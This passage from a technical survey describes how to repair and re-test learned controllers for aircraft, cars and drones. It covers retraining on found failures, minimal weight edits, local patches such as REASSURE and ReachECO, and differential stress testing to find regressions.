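| 82% network, trained further with 20% more images from conditions where it failed | 82% |
| 82% network, trained further with 20% more images of the intersection | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from variety in the training data. The random set did not emphasize failures, but retraining on it still removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The evenly spread set also reduced the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6 percent.

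The intersection remained a problem, so the researchers drew 50 percent of the next training set from the 400 metres around it, up from 20 percent. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, although it still typically strayed by several metres. The set stayed the same size, so other parts of the runway lost images, with the stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres falling from 40 percent of the set to 10 percent. The new network did worse than the previous two over the rest of the runway, but the gain at the intersection outweighed those losses and brought its overall score to 86 percent.

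The drop from 82 to 73 percent is harder to explain. An excess of intersection images doesn't seem to explain it, because the published proportions imply that the 200 metres nearest the intersection supplied about a quarter of the training images for both the 73 percent network and the 86 percent one. One difference is that the 86 percent network was new, while the 73 percent network continued from existing weights. The study doesn't isolate the cause, and chance in training may have played a part. Adding images from the network's worst stretch of runway made its overall results worse, even though adding the same number of random images improved them.

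Fremont and colleagues point out that a 14 percent failure rate is still far too high for a safety-critical system. TaxiNet was a prototype, and they did only one round of finding failures and retraining on them.

### Working out the right command

Correct answers were easy to get for TaxiNet because the simulator provided the aircraft's position. For a policy that moves the elevator, someone has to work out what the command should have been. The command that needs correcting may also come well before the last one before the failure, as in the Luton landing.

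*AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) corrects each failing run by replacing a stretch of its commands, starting no later than the violation. In the paper's example, a car with adaptive cruise control brakes too late and gets too close to the car ahead, and the replacement makes it brake earlier. A genetic algorithm searches for replacements that satisfy the requirement by a wide margin but differ little from the original commands. These aims conflict, so it returns several candidates. Lyu and colleagues tried choosing the one that was only just safe, the one that changed the commands least, or any safe one at random. They then retrained the network on the corrected runs.

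The tests covered six small networks, two each for cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a water tank. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new runs that were safe.

| Controller | Before | Just safe | Least changed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
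| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

Six of the 18 retrained networks were less safe than the originals, even though every corrected run in their training data was safe. The worst repair raised the failure rate of the first cruise controller from 2.6 to 24 percent. Commands that were only just safe gave the best result on the second cruise controller, even though a network copies its examples imprecisely and could turn such commands into unsafe ones. No way of choosing commands worked for all six controllers. But for each controller, the version that did best on the retraining runs also did best on the new runs, so an engineer could train all three versions and keep that one.

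The right command also depends on which policy flies next. An expert might turn safely into a narrow gap, while a weaker policy that made the same turn would hit the wall a moment later. *AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the failing policy test its own corrections. The policy is a 2-billion-parameter network that follows written instructions to guide a simulated drone to a target. It chooses how far to move forward, climb or turn, so it handles navigation rather than motor control.

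After each failed flight, the method goes through these steps:

1. It restores saved states from shortly before the failure and from progressively earlier in the flight.
2. At each state it tries the original action, other actions sampled from the policy, and simple rule-based ones such as climbing or steering around an obstacle.
3. After each action the policy flies on, and the method scores the flight by its progress toward the target, with a penalty for a failure and a bonus for a successful landing.
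4. It replays the original action, and drops the state unless that action fails again or scores clearly worse than the best alternative.
5. It flies the best alternatives again and keeps one only if it works a second time.

Wu and colleagues found that copying the rule-based actions directly made the policy worse, but that these actions were the most useful training examples after this check. Three rounds of retraining raised the success rate on 3,005 test routes from 46.4 to 67.5 percent and halved the collisions, though nearly a third of the flights still failed. Chance can't explain the gain, because flying the same policy twice changes its overall success rate by at most about two percentage points.

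### Protecting what already works

A policy that trains only on corrections can carry them over into ordinary flight. Wu and colleagues warn that if many corrections are turns, the drone starts turning where it has no need to. They therefore mix in states from successful flights, where the current policy's own action serves as the right answer. Training minimises:

(1 − λ) × error on the corrections + λ × departure from the old actions in successful flights

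The constant λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. If the normal landing were the only protected state, this method would produce the second repair for the two-weight policy. The unwanted 3.3 degrees at the third state would remain, because the formula does not include that state.

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, use a stricter method. They divide the possible starting states into small regions and use reachability analysis to find those from which the controller provably succeeds. These regions are protected. The method then makes small random changes to all the weights, looking for a higher value of:

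average ρ in the failing region + average log ρ in the protected regions

Here ρ is the robustness value, estimated from 100 simulated starts per region. The logarithm falls steeply as ρ approaches zero, from −2.3 at ρ = 0.1 to −4.6 at ρ = 0.01, so it penalises the search before a protected start fails. The method rejects any change that makes a protected start fail and repeats the proofs at the end.

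One test system was an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe. The other was the car in a valley.

| System and method | Proven regions that lost their proof | Failing regions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 9 of 141 | 730 of 896 |
| Underwater vehicle, protected | 0 of 141 | 730 of 896 |
| Car, unprotected | 29 of 366 | 189 of 523 |
| Car, protected | 0 of 366 | 123 of 523 |

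Protection left no additional regions unrepaired on the underwater vehicle, but it left 66 more unrepaired on the car. The nine underwater regions that were no longer proven safe after the unprotected repair may still have been safe, because the published counts imply that they showed no failures in simulation.

The counts for the car also show a gap in the protection. Before the repair, 11 regions had shown no failures but had no proof either, so the method used by Lu and colleagues left them unprotected. Afterwards, there were 10 more failing regions than the reported number of repairs would leave. Every proven region kept its proof, so the new failures must be among the 11 unprotected regions, nearly all of which seem to have got worse.

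For an aircraft the gap would be much larger, because proofs cover only a small part of its flight. The underwater network has only two inputs and two layers of 32 units, yet a single check of all 2,000 of its regions took about 130 hours of processor time. An engineer could protect sampled states instead of proven regions, but that would leave the states between the samples unprotected.

### Whether the loop ends

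*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses whether a strict version of the retraining loop ever finishes. In each round, a verifier finds the input at which the network violates its requirement most. Training then adjusts the weights until the network meets the requirement at every counterexample found so far. The loop finishes when the verifier finds no further violation, which proves that the network meets the requirement for every input in the specified set.

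The loop always ends when the model and the requirement are both linear and the inputs lie in a box, because the worst violation is then at a corner of the box. With five inputs there are 32 corners, so the loop can find at most 32 counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues prove a similar result for a single neuron.

Retraining may never end if the verifier returns just any counterexample instead of the worst one. Suppose a correction of strength θ has to be at least as large as a gust x, for every gust from 0 to 1, and training sets θ to the smallest value that handles the gusts found so far. If the verifier returns the worst gust, x = 1, training reaches the correct value, θ = 1, in one round. But another verifier might return gusts of 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Training raises θ to match each one, so every round removes a real failure, but θ never reaches 1/2 and the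 controller still fails for every gust of 1/2 or more.

Boetius and colleagues also show that the loop can run forever when the inputs have no limits. For ordinary neural networks with limited inputs, the most relevant case here, they could neither prove nor disprove that it ends. In their experiments on ACAS Xu networks, stopping at the first counterexample usually gave a faster repair than searching for the worst one, despite the theoretical risk.

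These results concern requirements on the network alone. In a closed loop, retraining also changes where the aircraft goes next. Wu and colleagues end each flight at its first failure, so a drone that learns to avoid one building may then hit another that it had never reached. They found new failures on the same routes after each round of retraining, though the earlier corrections still worked. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) likewise warn that retraining may introduce new kinds of failure and so has to be repeated. They work on the same taxiing task but retrain only on images from states that lead the aircraft off the runway, ignoring errors from which it recovers. Kresse and colleagues' closed-loop method is guaranteed to terminate, but it adds local patches instead of retraining the network.

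A loop that relies on a search instead of a verifier can also end too early, with rare failures still in the policy.

### Training against failures in advance

Engineers can also expose a policy to harmful conditions from the start. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to fly a simulated 4.9-kilogram aeroplane along a looping path in strong wind. A second network, the adversary, keeps changing the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients within limits based on flight data. The adversary loses whatever reward the policy gains. Training alternates between the two networks, so the disturbances get harder as the policy improves.

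For comparison, other policies were trained against random changes within the same limits. There were four policies of each kind, and each policy flew 1,000 times against a separately trained adversary.

| Training | Average distance from the path | Average of each flight's largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 rounds | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random, 500 rounds | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversarial, 100 rounds | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
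| Adversarial, 500 rounds | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Adversarial training gave the worst results after 100 rounds and the best after 500. Marquis and colleagues suggest that 100 rounds were too few for the policy to learn basic flying while also facing an opponent. After 500 rounds, all four adversarial policies had smaller average peak errors than any of the randomly trained ones. Each adversarial round uses about twice as much simulated flying, because the adversary must be trained too. But the randomly trained policies tracked no better after 500 rounds than after 100, so more flying alone probably wouldn't have made them as good as the adversarial ones.

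Faults in the aircraft itself are harder to train for, because they can require opposite corrections. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained policies for the same aeroplane with a stuck rudder or aileron. They explain that training on different faults can push shared weights in opposite directions, leaving a compromise that handles none of them well.

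The plain policy received a description of the fault as extra inputs. Other policies used a hypernetwork, a second network that adjusts the first one's internal calculations to suit the fault. In one version, it computes a scale and a shift for each hidden unit:

output = tanh(scale × (weighted inputs + bias) + shift)

The policy can then respond differently to different faults while using mostly the same weights. With a stuck rudder, the plain policy's worst error in the tests was 37 metres, against about 22 for the best hypernetwork policies. When the rudder fluttered for up to 10 seconds, a fault that none of the policies had trained for, the plain policy strayed as far as 160 metres, while the best hypernetwork policies stayed within 30.

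The plain policy had therefore learned to handle the faults it trained on but did badly on a related one. Hypernetworks do not reliably fix this either. Marquis and Farhood varied a setting that controls how much the second network can adjust the first. Values of 32 and 64 worked well, but at 48 the average peak error in flutter exceeded 150 metres. The aircraft also needs information about which surface has failed and where it is stuck. Neither study includes a flight test.

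In training, Marquis and Farhood limited the stuck positions to half of full deflection, because some larger deflections would leave too little control to follow the path. For the same reason, an engineer who adds bounces to the training set should leave out those that start in the losing set.

### When retraining is worth the risk

Retraining can remove a whole class of failures at once, without the engineer having to find the faulty weights. The engineers who trained TaxiNet on more varied images didn't have to work out how the network had responded to a shadow at 2 p.m., or write a rule for each kind of cloud. By contrast, the Hornet's engineers had to identify sideslip as the missing signal before they could change the control law. That kind of diagnosis may be impossible for a failure that depends on thousands of pixels.

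Diagnosis still makes retraining more efficient. The TaxiNet researchers learned which component to retrain from the test with true positions, and where variety alone had failed from the plot along the runway. Diagnosis can also show when retraining is the wrong repair. If the paint is hidden at an intersection, a single image may not contain enough information to locate the centreline, and the aircraft may need a map or a memory of earlier images. More training also can't make up for a missing sideslip measurement unless the policy can infer sideslip from its other inputs.

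The case for retraining is weakest when the original failure is very rare. The controllers that Fremont, Lyu, Wu and their colleagues tried to repair failed in 2 to 54 percent of test runs, so there was plenty of room to improve and a regression of several points was easy to see. Retraining is riskier for a landing policy that fails once in a million landings. If bounces make up one part in 40,000 of its training experience and the engineer raises that share to a tenth, bounces get 4,000 times their original weight in training. The policy may get better at bounces but slightly worse at everything else. If its failure rate in normal landings rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, a regression test of 4,000 landings would have only about a 4 percent chance of showing even one failure.

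## Repair by local patches

Engineers can patch a learned policy, although a careless change to shared weights can spread to states where nothing was wrong. That risk is one argument against learned policies, but careful repairs can limit it. An engineer can calculate the smallest weight change that corrects the failure, or leave the weights alone and add a correction that acts only where the policy fails. Both kinds of repair need software because, as Boetius and colleagues point out, the inner workings of a network are opaque to human engineers.

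### The smallest change to the weights

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, state the weight-editing problem formally. The engineer has a set S of inputs for which the network gives a wrong output, and looks for a change δ to the weights θ:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to A_x N(x; θ + δ) ≤ b_x for every x in S

N is the network's output, and A_x and b_x set linear limits on it, such as an elevator command between 3 and 5 degrees. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change to the weights, for example the sum of the absolute values of the individual changes. Keeping this change small is meant to preserve the network's behaviour on other inputs.

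That hope can fail, as their toy network shows. The network gives two options scores of 11 and −11, and the repair must make the second option win by at least 0.1. The smallest repair within one layer has size 2.21. Editing two layers reduces the size to 2.11, by changing one weight by 2.1 and another by 0.01. But the 0.01 change alone lowers the first score from 11 to 1, because a later weight multiplies its effect by 1,000.

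The damage can be severe in a larger network. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, examined an earlier method that makes the smallest possible change to a network's output layer. Using this method to change a handwritten-digit recognition network's answer on one image lowered its accuracy from 96.8 percent to 87.5 percent. Changing its answers on 25 images lowered it to 6.7 percent.

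The smallest change is also hard to compute. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. A weight in such a network affects both the slope of the output and the inputs at which units switch on or off. In an example from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), raising one weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope for inputs between 1 and 2, but also moves the start of that interval from 1 to 0.5.

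Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by running two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which units are on, and the other computes the output with the edited weights. The output then changes in proportion to each edit within a layer, so a standard technique called linear programming can find the smallest one. In their example, the output at an input of 0.5 has to fall from −0.5 to −0.8 or slightly lower, and the output at 1.5 has to rise from −1 to at least −0.2. With Δ for the change to each weight:

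- output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂
- output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

Meeting the first requirement takes a Δ₂ of at least 0.6. But a Δ₂ of 0.6 moves the second output the wrong way, from −1 to −1.9, so Δ₃ must be about 1.13 to bring it back. The correction still spreads, but the calculation accounts for the spread at every input the engineer has listed.

The same method can correct a whole region of inputs by setting limits at a finite number of key points, but in practice only when the region has one or two dimensions. Fu and Li add that the two-copy network's output can jump at the edge of a region. On an aircraft, that could cause a sudden change in the elevator command.

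Other methods choose which part of the network to edit. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, compare each neuron's output on good and bad inputs, then adjust only the neurons that seem most responsible for the error. They also give a simple formula for the result. Suppose that a share q of sampled inputs was already right, and that the repair corrects a share u of the wrong ones and breaks a share v of the right ones:

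share right after the repair = q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

Suppose a controller already handles 999 of every 1,000 inputs correctly. A repair that corrects every failure still creates more failures than it removes if it breaks more than about 0.1 percent of the cases that were already correct. When failures are rare, a repair's side effects therefore matter more than its success rate on those failures.

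### Adding a correction to one region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each one the output is a linear function of the inputs. REASSURE finds the region that contains the failing input and calculates a linear correction p(x) that brings every output in that region within the limits. It then builds a support network g(x), which equals 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it, so the patch applies the full correction inside the region and none once g reaches 0.

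Their worked example is a network with two hidden units:

y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs run from 0 to 1, and the output has to stay between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Both units are on there, so the output in that region is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. One correction that works is:

p = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂

The corrected output is 2.5x₁ − 0.5. In this region x₁ ranges from 0.2 to 1, so the output ranges from 0 to 2, as required. The correction printed in the paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, meets the upper limit but gives −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4). This error doesn't undermine the method, but it is a good reason to check a finished patch separately.

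The correction fades out over a thin strip around the region. Fu and Li prove that if the strip is thin enough, every neighbouring region that was correct stays correct, and regions that don't touch the repaired one don't change. On an aircraft, however, sensor noise near the edge might switch the correction on and off, because the full correction would appear over a tiny change in speed or pitch.

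Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a simplified version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. The network should have advised "strong right" whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, but it failed to in 87 regions. REASSURE corrected all of them in about 2.5 seconds, and accuracy on the training data fell only from 97.9 to 97.8 percent. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also corrected all 87, but accuracy fell to 85.6 percent. When only 20 or 50 of the regions had been repaired, their method also broke 8 percent of the correct regions in a mirror-image test with the other aircraft on the right, while REASSURE broke none.

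A patch can satisfy its limits and still make the controller perform worse. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) compares REASSURE with a weight-editing method and finds that REASSURE significantly reduces the network's performance inside the repaired regions. The weight-editing method, however, guarantees a correct output only for the samples it repaired, while REASSURE's guarantee covers the whole region around each sample.

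### When a correct patch comes too late

All these methods correct the output for a given input, so someone has to know which input needs correcting. In a closed loop, that input may be a state from well before the failure.

Kresse and colleagues use a simple car-following task in which a controller gives a new command every 0.1 seconds. Full braking reduces the closing speed by 100 metres per second every second, about 10 g, which is far more than a real car can manage. A collision is unavoidable if:

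gap ≤ (closing speed)² / (2 × 100)

At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, the losing set therefore begins at a gap of 8 metres. Suppose the gap is 11 metres and the controller doesn't brake. One step later, the gap is 7 metres. The cars haven't touched, but even with full braking from then on, the gap shrinks to 3.5 metres, then 1 metre, and the cars collide during the next step.

A patch that only blocks commands leading to a collision within one step would not change the controller's commands at 11 or 7 metres. If the controller keeps coasting, the patch first acts at 3 metres, when braking can no longer prevent the collision. Full braking at 11 metres would have stopped the car with 3 metres to spare.

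Single-step repair works if the engineer already knows the losing set, since the patch can then block any command that leads into it. For this car, one line of algebra defines the losing set. A bounced landing has no comparably simple formula, because the outcome depends on gusts, landing gear and spoilers as well as height and speed.

### Policies made of lookup tables

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, searches for the earlier state that needs repair. It works on policies that divide the state space into a finite number of boxes, called cells, and give one fixed command in each. They tested it on a type described by Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, which computes its commands in four stages:

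1. It compares each input with a series of thresholds and records a 1 for every threshold the input has reached.
2. Small lookup tables each read six of these bits and output a single bit. A second layer of tables does the same with the first layer's output.
3. For each action, a counter adds up the ones in its share of the final bits.
4. A last table converts the count into a command.

Training uses the same reinforcement learning algorithms that train ordinary networks to set the contents of the tables and the connections between them. The commands can change only where an input crosses a threshold, so the thresholds form the boundaries of the cells.

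Kresse and Lampert compared these lookup-table policies with standard networks on five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, none of which involved flight. On four tasks, the lookup-table policies' median scores were close to those of the standard networks or slightly better. On the fifth, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the lookup-table policy scored about 7,500 and the standard network about 11,500, so the restriction reduced the score by roughly a third.

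Parts of these policies are easier to read than ordinary networks. An engineer can see which inputs and thresholds the first layer uses, and could notice, for example, that a landing policy ignores descent rate below a certain height. Finding the reason for a particular command is much harder, because the standard version has about 2,000 tables with 64 entries each, or roughly 131,000 stored bits. Using a quarter as many tables leaves less to read, but it lowered the median score on a four-legged robot from 5,700 to 4,500.

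A decision tree is closer to what an engineer would want to edit. It uses a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs to choose a command. An engineer can train a tree to imitate a network, find the branch that handles a bounce and change the command at its end. But a small tree copies a smooth policy only roughly, while a large one may be no easier to understand than the lookup tables. The tree is also a new controller, so test results for the original network don't apply to it.

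### How ReachECO works back from a failure

The name ReachECO refers to engineering change orders, the small edits that circuit designers make to a finished chip instead of designing it again. The method alternates between reachability analysis and a search for better commands:

1. It moves boxes of states forward through the closed loop, splitting them at cell walls so that each box has a single command.
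2. It marks a box as failing if the vehicle could hit something before the next command, or if the next box touches the part of the losing set found so far.
3. For each failing box, it tries other commands. A command counts as safe only if every box it leads to also has a safe command, for as many steps as the search requires.
4. If no command works, the method goes back to the box one step earlier and requires one more safe step. It adds a box to the known losing set when every available command from it leads into that set.
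5. It then combines the repairs. Each cell can have only one command, so a constraint solver looks for a choice that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original policy. If two repairs conflict, the method steps further back and looks for another solution.
6. It resumes the forward calculation from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

Suppose the car's policy never brakes and the only replacement command is full braking. This example follows single states instead of boxes to keep it short. If the gap starts at 11 metres and the closing speed is 40 metres per second, the gap falls to 7 metres, then 3, and then the cars collide. ReachECO tries braking at 3 metres, which fails. It then goes back to 7 metres, where braking avoids a collision for the required two steps, so it accepts this repair for now.

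When the forward calculation resumes, the car reaches a gap of 1 metre, still closing at 20 metres per second, and can't stop in time. The search goes back to 3.5 metres, then 7, and finds no solution at either distance. At 11 metres, full braking keeps the car safe for the required four steps and brings the closing speed to zero.

Once the calculation succeeds, ReachECO turns the changes into a circuit:

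new command = old command + Σ g(x) × correction

The sum covers all the repaired cells. For each cell, g is 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. The circuit detects the cell from the threshold bits that the policy already computes, so the correction stops at the cell's boundary without fading out. The patch runs alongside the original circuit and adds no delay.

Outside the repaired cells, the policy gives the same commands as before. The vehicle's path there may still change, because a new command in a repaired cell can take it into cells it used to miss. Repeating the forward calculation accounts for these changes.

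### The guarantees and their conditions

Kresse and colleagues prove that if ReachECO returns a repaired controller, the vehicle avoids the unsafe states from every starting state in the chosen set. The guarantee lasts for the number of steps checked, or indefinitely if the boxes stop spreading into new states. It depends on the vehicle model being correct and on the boxes containing every motion the model allows.

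They also prove that the method always finishes and returns either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". The proof requires a finite number of cells, replacement commands and time steps, and a solver that finds a compatible set of repairs whenever one exists.

The third result is that ReachECO finds a repair if one exists among the commands it tries, within the accuracy of its boxes. Trying every possible command would give the strongest version of this guarantee, but Kresse and colleagues call that "largely aspirational" because the number of combinations grows too quickly. An answer of "unknown" therefore doesn't mean that the controller can't be repaired.

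### Car following

The car-following test compares ReachECO with other repairs. It used five lookup-table policies that collided in 12 to 33 percent of simulated runs before repair, so their failures were not rare. The table gives the average change on a scale where full braking is 1.

| Repair | Given the losing set? | Certificate | States with a changed command | Average change | Added parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
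| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 8.2% | 0.036 | 129 lookup tables |
| Retraining, lookup-table policy | Yes | Yes | 96.9% | 0.324 | None |
| Retraining, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 47.8% | 0.036 | None |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Yes | Not checked | 1.2% | 0.003 | 2,350 parameters |
| ReachECO, braking only | No | Yes | 12.6% | 0.057 | 211 lookup tables |
| Retraining for safety, ReLU network | No | No | 41.4% | 0.151 | None |

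Retraining the same kind of policy changed its command in nearly every state, while ReachECO changed it in about one in twelve. The retrained ReLU network had the same average change as ReachECO's policy, but spread over almost six times as many states. ReachECO's individual changes were therefore larger, and they were mostly near the edge of the losing set. ReachECO took about 2 seconds when given the losing set. Retraining took 25 seconds for the lookup-table policy and nearly half an hour for the ReLU network.

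REASSURE changed the fewest states, but its network also needed less correction. Before repair, the network collided in 12.7 percent of runs, about half the average for the lookup-table policies. The verification tool couldn't handle a network with a patch attached, so the repaired controller has no certificate and might still be unsafe.

After ReachECO's repair, none of the five policies collided in 1,000 runs each, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The certificates have no time limit and cover about 96 percent of the starting states within 100 metres where an approaching car could still avoid a collision.

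Knowing the losing set makes the search much faster. With starting gaps of up to 30 metres, ReachECO took an average of 163 seconds when it didn't record losing states as it went, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it had the exact formula for the set. With gaps of up to 100 metres and no formula, it had to look more than ten steps ahead, which was practical only with full braking as the single replacement command. But an aircraft in a bounce may have no single command that is always safest.

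### Docking and steering around obstacles

In the spacecraft docking task from the closed-loop verification competition, ReachECO certified three lookup-table policies all the way to docking, which took more than 850 time steps. No tool in the 2025 competition could certify the original 40-step problem for its full set of starting states, but those tools had to analyse a standard network, which is much harder to verify than a policy with one command per cell.

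ReachECO changed 5 cells in one of the three policies, none in another, and 3,309 in the third, which had violated the speed limit in about a quarter of runs from the certified starting region. Those 3,309 cells are less than 0.001 percent of the total of about 690 million.

The policy that needed no changes still violated the limit in 4.4 percent of runs that started from a circle 130 metres from the dock. The certificate was still correct, because it covered only a narrow region and every failure started outside it.

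In the third task, a simulated car steers around two obstacles. The original policy had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible one at the third time step. ReachECO produced a certified policy in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells.

### What a patch leaves open

Those 39 changes may have repaired a fault that didn't exist. The sampled runs almost never entered several of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues say these cells could contain rare failures that sampling missed, or be false alarms caused by boxes that were too large. The 1,000 runs without a failure don't rule out either explanation, since they show only that the failure probability is probably below 0.3 percent. If a long search found no concrete failing run through those cells, it would be reasonable to try smaller boxes before changing the policy.

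A patch also doesn't explain the fault, so the engineer can't tell where else it will appear. In Fu and Li's digit tests, the original network had 98.0 percent accuracy on 10,000 test images. After REASSURE corrected 100 of its errors on those images, accuracy was 99.0 percent, a gain of 100 images. The patches therefore seem to have corrected the chosen images and almost nothing else. TaxiNet's estimates went wrong when the aircraft's shadow entered the picture. Patching individual images would not work for a system like that, but retraining on varied images fixed the whole class of errors.

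REASSURE can also attach its patch to a later layer of the network, where similar images have more similar representations. The correction may then carry over to other images that trigger the same fault, but it is no longer confined to a known region of inputs. On a larger image network, accuracy fell from 83.1 to 81.3 percent after 20 such repairs.

Like retraining, a patch can't make up for a missing measurement. If the policy receives the same inputs in a safe state and a dangerous one, any patch changes the command in both.

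The controller also grows as patches accumulate. REASSURE added an average of 66 parameters for each region of the collision-avoidance network, so repairing all 87 regions added about 5,700, nearly twice the size of the original network. ReachECO's largest docking repair changed a tiny share of the cells but added about 6,400 lookup tables to a circuit of about 6,900. Kresse and colleagues suggest that future work could make the patches more compact.

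The number of cells grows even faster. With the docking policy's thresholds, a quadrotor with 12 state variables would have about 3 × 10²⁶ cells. ReachECO examines only the cells that the vehicle can reach, but gusts would enlarge that set. None of its three tests included gusts, and the controllers in them received the vehicle's exact state. A landing policy would have to handle gusts, sensor errors and contact with the runway, and it would have to be a lookup-table policy or something similar from the start.

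## Re-testing and approval after a repair

A repaired controller will usually pass the runs that exposed its fault, because the engineer fitted the repair to them. Retraining adds those runs to the training data, and a patching tool solves directly for the outputs they need. A pass therefore confirms little more than that the repair method worked on those runs. The AUTOREPAIR tests showed that a network retrained on safe runs can still become less safe.

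### Held-out failures, a fresh search and normal flight

The engineer can get better evidence that a repair works by setting some failures aside before the repair begins. If a search has found 60 landings that fail after a bounce, for example, the engineer can use 40 for the repair and keep 20 for the re-test. Searches often return many slight variations of one failing run, and these have to stay in the same group. Otherwise the re-test will contain near-copies of the training data.

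If the repaired controller passes all 20 held-out landings, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that it still fails in less than 14 percent of the landings where the old controller failed. To lower that limit to 1 percent, it must pass about 300 held-out landings without a failure. Both figures assume that the held-out landings are a fair sample of the ways the old controller failed. A search that looks only for the most likely failure doesn't produce a fair sample.

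Held-out failures also become a weaker test each time a team reuses them. Suppose a team tries ten repairs that each fix only 80 percent of such failures. The chance that a given repair passes all 20 held-out failures is about 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 11 percent. Once the team has used held-out failures to choose or adjust a repair, it needs new ones to test that repair.

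Held-out failures come from the old controller, so testing on them can't reveal a failure that the repair created. To find one, the engineer has to run a new search on the repaired controller. If the first search needed 2,000 runs on average to find a failure, and the new one finds none in 6,000, an equally easy failure would have had only about a 5 percent chance of going undetected. The remaining failures may be harder to find, so it is sensible to do more runs than that. Each run should also continue past the point where the old runs ended, because the repaired aircraft may fail later.

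In normal flight, the engineer should compare the two controllers on measurements such as touchdown load, as well as counting failures. Flying both through the same gusts reduces the number of landings needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gusts make the touchdown load vary by about 0.15 g from landing to landing. Detecting an average rise of 0.01 g then takes about 1,800 landings with each controller. If both controllers meet identical gusts and the difference within each pair of landings varies by only 0.03 g, 36 pairs are enough. To rule out a new failure as rare as one in a million, the engineer still needs the 3 million failure-free runs that the 3/n rule requires.

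### Searching for failures in only one of two controllers

Lee and colleagues extended AST to look for regressions directly. Their method, differential adaptive stress testing (DAST), runs two copies of the simulator in parallel, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. In a re-test, these would be the new and old controllers. At each step the search picks one random seed and gives it to both copies. Its total reward is:

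reward = new controller's score − old controller's score + log-likelihood of both runs

As in AST, a score is R for a failure and −d for a miss. For a landing with a limit of 2.6 g, let d be the margin below the limit and let R be 10. Leaving out the likelihoods, the rewards are:

| New controller's touchdown | Old controller's touchdown | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 g | 1.9 g | 10.7 |
| 2.5 g | 1.9 g | 0.6 |
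| 1.9 g | 1.9 g | 0 |
| 2.8 g | 2.8 g | 0 |
| 1.9 g | 2.8 g | −10.7 |

The search therefore favors landings that only the new controller fails. A landing that both controllers fail scores zero, so the search doesn't waste time on gusts that no controller could handle.

The shared seed produces the same disturbances only while the two systems behave alike. Once their paths separate, the disturbance model may draw different values for each, because its probabilities depend on the system's state. A failure in one system could then be partly due to harsher disturbances. The engineer can check this by replaying the exact disturbances from the failing run with the old controller.

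Lee and colleagues tried DAST on ACAS X, the collision avoidance system from their AST study, using TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, as the baseline. They ran 3,000 search passes for each of 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. They then swapped the two systems' roles and repeated the search.

| | ACAS X tested, TCAS as baseline | TCAS tested, ACAS X as baseline |
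|---|---|---|
| Runs kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Runs with a near mid-air collision | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters that produced them | 10 | 22 |

The experiment showed that a search can find regressions in a system that is safer overall. In randomly drawn encounters, ACAS X had about a fifth fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS, but DAST found encounters in which only ACAS X failed. In one, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could respond. It then strengthened those instructions without reversing them, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS gave no instruction, and the aircraft passed safely.

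Several of these failures occurred because ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft climb or descend fast. A designer might reasonably accept that tradeoff. Likewise, after a repair, the engineer has to decide whether removing a common failure is worth adding a rarer one.

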